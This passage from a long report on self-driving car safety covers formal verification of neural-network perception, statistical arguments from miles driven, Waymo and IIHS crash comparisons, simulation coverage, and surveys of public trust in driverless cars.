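If no contract works in all conditions, researchers can drop some of the conditions. Li, Yang and colleagues did this in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) for an aircraft that lands using a camera. Their algorithm starts with a wide range of conditions and shrinks it until both parts of the contract hold. It found ranges of daylight and sun angle in which the aircraft could land safely, and showed that a low sun could make landing unsafe. A car company could use the same procedure to set part of its operational design domain, which would be better than choosing the limits by judgement alone.

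### Correcting perception during the drive

A car cannot check an estimate against *M*(*x*) while driving, because the true state *x* is unknown. Miao and colleagues' software instead uses the contract to work out which true states could have produced a given estimate. In the braking example, if estimates may be 10% too high or too low, an estimate of 23.9 metres could come from any true distance between 21.75 and 26.6 metres. The software passes the most dangerous of these, 21.75 metres, to the controller.

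They proved that a car corrected in this way stays safe under three assumptions:

- The controller is safe when perception is perfect.
- The set of possible states always includes the true one.
- Any command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

The last assumption is reasonable for braking, since a car that brakes early enough for a near obstacle also brakes early enough for a distant one. It is harder to justify for steering. A sharp left turn may keep a car from leaving the right side of its lane, but the same turn could take a car on the left side out of the lane.

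The team tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. LaneNet found the lane and the YOLO detector found the other car. To learn which true states could have produced each estimate, the researchers recorded three hours of driving in 20 kinds of weather, which gave about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. They used the pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, which gives a spread of answers instead of one.

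The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the real networks, it was safe in all nine scenarios with clear skies but crashed or left its lane in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe. In these 33 scenarios, the car took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so it did not become safe by driving much more slowly.

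Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to cases where the set of possible states left out the true one, which violated the second assumption. On scenarios outside the training data, the set included the true state 91.2% of the time, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the other 8.8%. The steering method also made a large difference. With the same perception networks, the same correction prevented failure in all 15 bad-weather scenarios under one steering method, 12 under another and only six under the third.

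This method seems unable to handle an object that perception misses completely. If the software had to allow for an unseen car at any distance on an apparently empty road, the worst case would be a car directly ahead, and the software would never let its own car move.

### Error tables and Markov chains

Under a contract, an error is either acceptable or not. A network that occasionally makes a large error will violate any useful contract, so some researchers instead give each kind of error a probability. They take these probabilities from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each label to each kind of object.

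*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) works through an example with a car and a pedestrian on the pavement. In its table, which uses made-up numbers for illustration, the network labels a pedestrian correctly in 10 of 15 frames, as another object in two, and as nothing in three.

The road is a row of 65 cells, and the car must stop in cell 56, just before the pedestrian. Its speed is the number of cells it moves per step, and can change by at most one each step. The controller treats every label as correct. It prepares to stop if the label is "pedestrian", slows to a speed of one if the label is another object, and speeds up if the label is "nothing". Since each label has a known probability, so does each possible next state of the car. The result is a Markov chain, a model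 in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the car meets the requirement.

A car that starts at a speed of 10 has just enough room to stop, provided it slows down at every step. At the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "other object" will make it slow down, but at the last step only "pedestrian" will make it stop. The probability of success is

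$$\left(\frac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \frac{10}{15} \approx 0.089$$

(The paper prints 0.895, which is ten times the correct value.) So with a network that is right two thirds of the time, this car stops in the right place about 9% of the time. Cars that start at a lower speed do better because they have time to recover from a mistake.

Tuning the network to report more pedestrians makes the car stop for more of the real ones, but it also makes the car stop more often when the pavement is empty, which violates another requirement. Badithela and colleagues conclude that improving either kind of accuracy alone cannot satisfy all the requirements.

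The guarantee is a probability, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the table of error rates. The calculation treats mistakes in successive frames as independent, which is optimistic when the same child is hard to see in all of them. It also uses the same error rates at every distance. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that networks detect nearby objects better, and that missing one pedestrian in a group may not matter because the car will stop for the others anyway. Later work therefore uses separate tables for different distances and counts errors according to whether they would change the car's plan.

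The probabilities in the table are also estimates from a limited number of images. Some researchers calculate a confidence interval for each one, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a Markov model from such intervals. It combines the proof with a check on whether the model suits the place where the vehicle will operate.

### Assumptions derived from worst-case perception

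Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, started with no data about perception. They assumed that perception could output anything, and had a computer work out which outputs the vehicle could tolerate.

The vehicle was a taxiing aircraft. TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

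The team divided position and heading into three bands each, and modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as a system of states. They checked that this system was safe with perfect perception. Next they allowed every possible estimate in every state, found all the ways the system could fail, and worked backwards to the estimates that made failure unavoidable. The computed rule forbids only those estimates. It is the weakest possible assumption, meaning that a network keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it obeys the rule.

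For the three-band model, which has 99 states, a laptop computed a rule with seven states in less than a tenth of a second. With 101 position bands, the model has 92,709 states and the rule has 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

The rule allows quite large mistakes. If the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable, including one that puts it close to the line. All three lead to the left turn the aircraft needs. An industrial partner is using these conditions to decide what to require of the network.

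A second version of the rule uses only the estimates, so it can serve as a runtime monitor. It doesn't need the true position because the aircraft starts from a known place and the model predicts where each command will take it. If an estimate would lead to a dangerous command, the monitor aborts the run. A model checker confirmed that with this monitor, the aircraft never leaves the taxiway.

But using error rates measured on 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of an abort approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. This is partly because, when the aircraft was well to the left of the line, the network placed it in the middle band 68% of the time.

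An aircraft on a taxiway can simply stop, whereas a car on a freeway needs a safe fallback such as the stored manoeuvre in Pek's safety layer. The monitor also depends on predicting the vehicle's position from its own commands. This may work for staying in a lane, at least briefly, but the monitor can't predict a pedestrian's path from the car's commands. The guarantee involves no probabilities and holds for any network, but it covers only dangers that the model of motion can predict.

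### Image generators in place of the camera

Other researchers include the image itself, which contracts, error tables and derived assumptions all leave out. They join one of the image generators described earlier to the network that controls the vehicle, add the equations of motion, and use a verifier to work out where the vehicle could go.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced the idea for a taxiing aircraft. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, extended it to a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into a grid of 10,000 cells. For each cell, they asked whether a car that starts anywhere inside it always stops in time.

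The team first ran 5,000 simulations from random starting points in each cell, which showed that roughly a third of the cells were unsafe. Many of these would probably be unsafe for any car, such as those where it is travelling at 30 metres per second with 5 metres to go. They then tried to prove the other cells safe for two controllers, one built from a convolutional network (the traditional design for images) and one that uses a transformer.

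| Number of cells | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 3,463 | 3,517 |
| Proved safe, one step at a time | 0 | 390 |
| Proved safe, two steps at a time | 384 | 2,890 |
| Proved safe, three steps at a time | 2,669 | 5,707 |
| Still undecided | 3,868 | 776 |

The zero is surprising because it applies even to cars that are 60 metres away and barely moving. It comes from rounding outwards to whole cells, each 60 centimetres long. A car travelling at 0.3 metres per second moves only 1.5 centimetres in one 0.05-second step, but the method has to allow that it might have reached the next cell. After two steps it might be in the cell after that, and eventually at the obstacle. Cai and colleagues reduced the problem by chaining together several copies of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion, and rounding only at the end of the chain. The verifier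 took too long on chains of more than three copies.

They also tested the convolutional controller acting five times a second instead of 20. It braked slightly worse, and the number of unsafe cells rose by 4.4%, but the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%. The slower controller was therefore a little more dangerous but much easier to verify, so the size of the proved region is not a reliable measure of safety.

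This method gives a guarantee without probabilities, but only for images the generator can produce. In the braking study, four numbers control everything in the image apart from the distance, and each could vary by only 0.01 in either direction. Wider ranges and sharper images would need faster verification methods. The 2021 study includes a measure of how many plausible images its generator can produce, which indicates how many the guarantee leaves out.

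### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a bound with a known probability of holding. Take *N* past errors, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the one in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next error will be no larger than this one with probability at least 1 − *α*. With 99 past errors and *α* = 5%, for example, the bound is the 95th smallest. This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the bound. The method assumes nothing about how the network works or how its errors are distributed. It does assume that the new error comes from the same source as the old ones, so that shuffling them all would make no difference.

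Frames from one drive violate that assumption, because each resembles the one before. Researchers therefore treat a whole drive as a single observation. The simplest way to get 95% confidence across a 50-frame drive is to require 99.9% for each frame, but this makes the bounds very loose. Bounds that vary during the drive are tighter.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, observed that errors often depend more on where the vehicle is than on how long it has been driving. A camera image may blur at high speed, for instance, and lidar may struggle near a particular corner. Their method gives each region of the state space its own bound:

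1. Record many drives, with the true states and the estimates.
2. Divide the possible states into regions, and give each region *i* a share *α*ᵢ of the total permitted failure probability *α*.
3. For each drive that enters a region, take its largest error there. Apply the sorting rule to these largest errors to get the region's bound *η*ᵢ.
4. Compute every state the vehicle could reach if the error never exceeds *η*ᵢ in region *i*, and check that none of them is unsafe.

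The probability that at least one bound fails during a drive is no greater than the sum of the shares:

$$\Pr(\text{some bound fails}) \le \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_M = \alpha$$

With *α* = 5%, the computed states therefore contain an entire new drive with probability at least 95%. A search algorithm chooses the regions and the shares using different drives from the ones that set the bounds, because reusing the same drives would make the bounds look better than they are.

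The team tried the method on two simulated vehicles. One was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images. The other was a one-tenth-scale racing car that used lidar to take a corner between walls. The researchers recorded 4,000 drives for each vehicle and kept half for testing.

On Mountain Car, using seven regions made the range of reachable positions 21% narrower than with the best bounds that vary with time, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. For the racing car, most of the large errors occurred near the corner, so the bounds could be tight elsewhere. With nine regions, the method proved that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls as long as the bounds hold, only about a centimetre more than the best time-based result of 19.99. The bounds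 held throughout 97.5% of the test drives, above the promised 95%.

The guarantee is modest by the standards of road safety. Each racing drive lasted five seconds, so an hour contains 720 of them. If 5% broke a bound, that would be 36 an hour, the same number as in the braking example. Breaking a bound doesn't necessarily cause a crash, but the proof no longer rules one out.

The guarantee also applies only to drives like the recorded ones, with the same track, range of starting positions and controller. If engineers change the controller, the car will visit different states, so they need to record new drives and repeat the computation, which took 212 hours for the racing car. Geng and colleagues have connected statistics and proof rigorously, but only for a car turning one corner without traffic.

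### Is a statistical guarantee enough?

A sceptic could object that the uncertainty remains, because the proof covers braking and steering, which were never the main worry, while the claim about perception rests on samples. Sayan Mitra, who helped develop perception contracts, told Quanta Magazine that the assurance that a network stays within its bounds is statistical. Of the methods above, only the derived monitor and the image generator avoid relying on statistical assurance. The monitor does so by aborting the run, and the generator by restricting the proof to artificial images.

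The proof is still useful because it identifies exactly what engineers must measure. They learn little from an hour on a test track without a crash, but the same hour provides 36,000 frames in which to compare an estimated distance with the true one. Many of those frames are nearly the same, so they count for far fewer independent measurements, but engineers still learn much more from them than from the absence of a crash. Perception errors are also far more common than crashes, so engineers can estimate how often these errors happen without waiting for a fleet's crash rate. When something does go wrong, the contract helps locate the fault, as it did in the 12 scenarios that Miao and colleagues could not rescue.

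The objection is strongest for very rare errors. Conformal prediction needs at least 19 recorded drives to give any bound with 95% confidence. For a failure probability of one in a million, it needs 999,999 drives, and the bound is then the largest error in the collection. If the network completely missed a pedestrian in even one of those drives, the largest error is effectively infinite and the bound is useless.

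The other serious problem is that conditions change, and no amount of summer data can provide a guarantee for snow. Mitra and colleagues say that guarantees built on recorded data are valid only within a narrow operational design domain. They add that real-world labelled data is expensive, and that cheap simulated data may not match real streets. Researchers are looking for ways to tell when a measured error rate no longer applies. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) trains four copies of a lidar detector from different random starting points and uses their disagreement as a warning sign. The system reports a car only if at least three copies detect it. Disagreement is useful, but copies trained on the same data can all miss the same object.

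The reply therefore answers the complaint that these guarantees are vague, but it does not supply the missing data. For a collision like the one in Santa Monica, a useful contract would limit how long perception can take to add a child to its list after she comes into view. Engineers could measure that time with a dummy and a row of parked cars, in sun, rain and darkness, and then use a proof to turn the limit into a maximum speed for passing the cars, but none of these studies has done this yet.

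## Evidence from miles driven, simulation and crash records

Perception errors happen often enough for engineers to count them in an afternoon, but deaths are far rarer. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A small fleet of self-driving cars could therefore drive for years without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

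### How many miles without a death are enough

Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability *F* of a death. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is

$$(1-F)^n \approx e^{-Fn}$$

For a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers, *F* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Such a fleet has about a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, so a death-free record of that length could easily be luck.

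To claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human one, a company has to drive so far that a fleet at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

$$e^{-Fn} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{F} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Kalra and Paddock arrived at the same figure in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND. The 95% means that a fleet at the human rate would pass this test only one time in 20. It is not the probability that a fleet that passes is safe.

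Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Fleets have since grown much larger. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless miles in four metropolitan areas at 170.7 million by the end of 2025, and Waymo reports about 263 million for the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin six months later. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about a year and a half. But a company can only drive that far by putting many cars into ordinary traffic, so anyone who has to approve a car before launch needs other evidence. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until many of the cars are already on the road.

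### After the first death

A fleet that has had one death can still pass, but it has to drive further. The company now needs a distance at which a fleet at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of one death or none:

$$e^{-Fn}(1 + Fn) = 0.05$$

The solution is *Fn* = 4.74, or 435 million miles. The same method gives the distances for more deaths:

| Deaths | Miles needed | Deaths per 100 million miles |
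|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 0 |
| 1 | 435 million | 0.23 |
| 2 | 578 million | 0.35 |
| 3 | 711 million | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.56 billion | 0.64 |

The last column shows how good the fleet's record has to be at that point. Even after ten deaths, it must be about 40% better than the human rate of 1.09, because with so few deaths, luck could account for a smaller difference. The table also assumes that the company chooses the distance in advance. If it checks after every death and stops as soon as the figures look good, a fleet at the human rate will pass more than one time in 20.

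The smaller a fleet's safety improvement over human drivers, the more miles it takes to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would have only an even chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence after 5 billion miles. An 80% chance would require more than 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the improvement were 5%.

These larger figures come from a formula that approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend it only when they expect more than 30 failures. For a fleet that is 80% safer than human drivers, the formula gives about 177 million miles, which is too low because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million,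 which a large robotaxi company could drive within a few years.

Injury rates are much easier to measure than death rates because injuries are about 70 times as common. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and 161 million miles would usually be enough to detect a 20% improvement.

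### How updates weaken the record

The calculation assumes that *F* stays the same for every mile, but a software update can change it. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death, using ten successive software versions for 27.5 million miles each. The latest version's record alone shows only that its death rate is below 10.9 per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human rate.

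Miles driven before an update are still useful evidence, since most updates change only a small part of the car's behaviour. But somebody has to argue that the new version is similar enough to the old one, and the mileage alone can't show that. Proofs are easier to repeat. After every code change, a developer can rerun the quicker model-checking searches that König and colleagues used on a highway planner, but can't repeat 275 million miles of driving.

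Waymo combines all its software releases in its main analysis because, it says, dividing the miles into smaller groups would make real differences harder to detect, and recent miles make up a growing share of the total as the fleet expands. This is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but it provides weaker evidence about a new release. Waymo says it uses a separate process to decide whether a new release is ready.

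### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's analysis covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, through June 2026, in the four areas above and Atlanta. It counts crashes whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
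| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At the human benchmark rate, the fleet would have had 841 more injury crashes than it did.

Waymo shows 95% confidence intervals as error bars on its charts. Recalculating them from its figures, and treating the human benchmark as exact, gives a reduction of about 79% to 85% for injury crashes. The range for serious crashes is wider, about 85% to 99%, because Waymo's cars were in only three, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for either difference. The intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark, which could matter more than chance.

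The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates, and cover only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this increase, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

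The average also combines different kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and Waymo reports a smaller improvement for them than for any other type. This fits the proofs about following distance, since keeping that distance prevents a car from hitting the one in front but does little to stop the car behind from hitting it.

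Waymo includes deaths among the three serious crashes. It doesn't report them separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used Waymo's mileage, about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, but built a separate human benchmark. At the time, companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that in 78% of them a reasonable person would not have called the police.

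That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of non-fatal injury crashes was 81% lower, with an interval of 68% to 89%. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where there was very little data. Its overall rate fell from 1.75 in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, so there is no sign that a year of updates made the cars worse.

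Both studies show an improvement over human drivers, but they use very different benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including quieter places where Waymo seldom drives. Waymo's geographic weighting is fairer in principle, but the size of the improvement depends on choices like this.

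Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but this is only weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. In their data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. (This is higher than 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles and would have none in that distance about a third of the time.

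At the same rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo has had at most three, assuming it has classified all its serious crashes. If only one of the three was fatal, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a fleet with the human rate would have one or fewer fatal crashes less than 2% of the time. If all three were fatal, luck is more plausible, because such a fleet would have three or fewer 15% of the time. This calculation is rough because the IIHS benchmark covers earlier years and is not adjusted for the streets Waymo uses.

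About half the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, which complicates the injury figures because there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined this effect using crashes from several driverless operators. Among the more serious crashes, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers in how often these more serious crashes injure someone. That percentage doesn't apply to Waymo's lower crash rate, which is a separate measurement. Airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in crashes where an airbag opens is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

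Jang also compared types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data. Driverless cars had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and relatively few in which one vehicle turned across another's path. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they hit the other vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit, whereas human drivers hit and were hit equally often.

However, the descriptions come from the companies that operate the cars. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify them, and checked the results against other fields in the reports. In 26 crashes, the contact points indicated that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way, apparently because its answers reflected the company's wording. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result. Of the crashes where a report named a police agency, 46% had descriptions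 that didn't mention the police and made the crash seem too minor to report. Any study that relies on these descriptions, including the IIHS one, could have similar errors.

Insurance claims are a useful check on crash records because they come from a different source. Swiss Re, an insurer working with Waymo, found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the advantage.

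Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that the average human driver is too low a standard for self-driving cars. Teoh and colleagues also say that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but only in particular traffic conflicts, since nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The average is still the right benchmark for estimating how many crashes the service prevents, though it is less useful for deciding whether a particular crash was acceptable.

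In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier presents two opposing arguments that compare driverless cars to a medical trial. A neurosurgeon argues that cities should expand robotaxis quickly, because doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works extremely well. Others, who wrote a book on driving software, reply that regulators would have halted a drug trial after this many deaths. The second argument is weak as it stands, because a trial compares deaths with and without the treatment. But the first overlooks that trials are reliable because researchers assign patients at random and keep the treatment fixed, whereas Waymo chooses where its cars drive and keeps changing the software.

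None of these results applies to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash per mile.

### Simulated miles and test coverage

Driving in simulation is much cheaper than driving on roads, and some American companies claim 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on model checking, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in October 2026 that such totals prove very little about safety. He argued that a total is meaningless unless the company relates it to real driving and states the weather, the roads and the type of car. He also said that nobody has a theory of coverage for self-driving cars, meaning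 a way to show that the tests include every kind of dangerous situation.

A calculation illustrates the first objection. For 10 billion miles without a death, the earlier formula gives a death rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles, about 36 times lower than that of human drivers. But the formula assumes that the miles are a fair sample of real driving, and a company could reach the same total by simulating one quiet street repeatedly.

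In ordinary software, a tester can measure coverage, meaning which lines and branches of the code the tests have run. If no test has run the branch for a failed brake sensor, the tester knows to add one that does. A neural network has hardly any branches like that. A single photograph of an empty road can run every line of its code, so full coverage is almost no evidence that the network recognises pedestrians.

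Testers can try to cover situations instead of code. Sifakis estimates that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres. Engineers can check each one separately, but they must also check sequences of them. There are 225 possible sequences of two manoeuvres and about 760,000 of five, not counting variations in weather, hidden pedestrians or other drivers.

Sifakis is asking for more than testers usually achieve even with conventional software. Tests can run every branch of a program and still miss the one value that makes it divide by zero. So the lack of complete coverage can't be enough, by itself, to reject a safety claim. (Sifakis also has a professional interest in the subject, as chief scientific adviser to an innovation centre at CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030.)

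A company can argue that it doesn't need to test every dangerous situation if it can show that untested ones are rare. Data from road miles can help show this. Engineers can sort everything unusual the fleet meets into types, such as a mattress in the lane or a cyclist riding the wrong way. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next unusual event is of a new type is roughly the share of past events whose type has appeared only once. If 50 out of 10,000 events were the only ones of their type, the chance is about 0.5%. Engineers can reproduce the known types in simulation with many variations, and use the estimate to judge how likely the fleet is to meet a type they haven't seen. But the estimate depends on how finely they define the types and on the fleet driving in the same places as before.

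Simulation can also start from real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative, because software that doesn't speed or drink will seldom start such a crash. Reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

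Finally, a company can check its simulations against what happens on the road. Waymo's injury record is now long enough for this, so Sifakis's criticism applies less to a service that has driven hundreds of millions of miles on the same kinds of street. It still applies fully to a car that has driven few real miles, or to an established one that moves to a new kind of road.

### A utility pole and a closed freeway

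Crash rates also leave out some failures. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a report that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays rarely appear in the crash data, even though they could lead to a death. Other failures appear only as a single minor entry, which doesn't show how many cars have the same fault.

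In May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over to collect a passenger in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. The poles there stood level with the road, without a kerb. Nobody was hurt, so the crash adds nothing to the injury figures. But every car in the fleet ran the same software, and Waymo recalled all 672 of them. Waymo said that the software had given the pole a low damage score, which is an estimate of the harm from hitting it, and that the car's map showed no hard edge to the road there.

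Formal verification might have caught this fault, depending on the specification. The software had evidently detected the pole, since it gave the pole a score. If the specification had required the car never to touch any object listed by the perception system, a model checker that allowed objects of every score would have found that the planner could drive into some of them, and would have printed an example.

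That requirement is too strict for a real car, which has to drive over leaves and through the occasional plastic bag. A practical version would exempt objects with a low damage score, but a planner could then satisfy it and still drive into a pole whose score was wrongly low. The proof would depend on another assumption about perception, that the scores are right. Engineers could add a separate rule that the car must never drive into anything fixed and taller than its bumper, whatever the score. The car would sometimes stop for a harmless bush, but that seems acceptable at a pick-up point. Tests could also have found the fault if someone had thought to include poles without a kerb. CaoCao's project with Sifakis begins with where and how a robotaxi stops for passengers.

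Waymo's crash analysis covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so the 82% reduction isn't evidence about freeways. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101. Entering a closure also doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits something.

A proof about following distance or braking would not have prevented this. A proof that the planner never crosses a line of cones would help only if the perception system recognised the line, even after a truck had knocked over some of the cones. A more robust design would make the car leave the freeway, or stop somewhere safe, whenever the road no longer matched its map. Engineers could prove that the planner always responds when the car detects a mismatch, but they would have to measure how reliably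 the car detects one.

The fourth car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. It needed a rule such as "Never overtake a police vehicle that is slowing all lanes", which is easy to write in temporal logic, and proving that a planner follows it would probably be routine. But a proof covers only the rules that somebody has written down, so a planner without this one could pass every other check and still try to overtake.

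## Surveys and experiments on fear of death and fear of financial loss

Waymo's cars have had about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but few Americans consider driverless cars safer. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US adults, 65% said that a car driven by an average person is currently safer to ride in, while only 7% chose a driverless car. This distrust suggests that people care whether driving software is safe.

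### What people say about driverless cars

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) lists the responses as 43% not at all comfortable, 28% not too comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% very or extremely comfortable. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points.

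The Transportation Heartbeat of America survey covered 8,567 US adults in February and March. Batur and Pendyala report in *America meets the self-driving car* that 25% would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, and 16% would feel comfortable sharing the ride with strangers. The same software would drive the car on both trips, so the drop must come from the other passengers, and answers about comfort therefore measure more than trust in the software. But only 22% would feel comfortable walking or cycling near such a car, even though they would not be sharing a ride or giving up the wheel. In YouGov's survey, 62% would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, compared with 26% in a city without them.

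People in other countries are wary too. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, collected between late 2022 and early 2026. On average, 57% would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. Japanese and South Korean respondents were more relaxed, and Filipinos were the least relaxed. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,000 Britons, 85% said they would take a taxi with a human driver and 6% a driverless one if cost and convenience were equal.

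It is less clear whether this wariness is growing. In a survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 61% of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66% a year earlier, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). The share who would trust one rose from 9% to 13%, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. But over a longer period, AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with the idea of robotaxis and more comfortable with fully automated trains.

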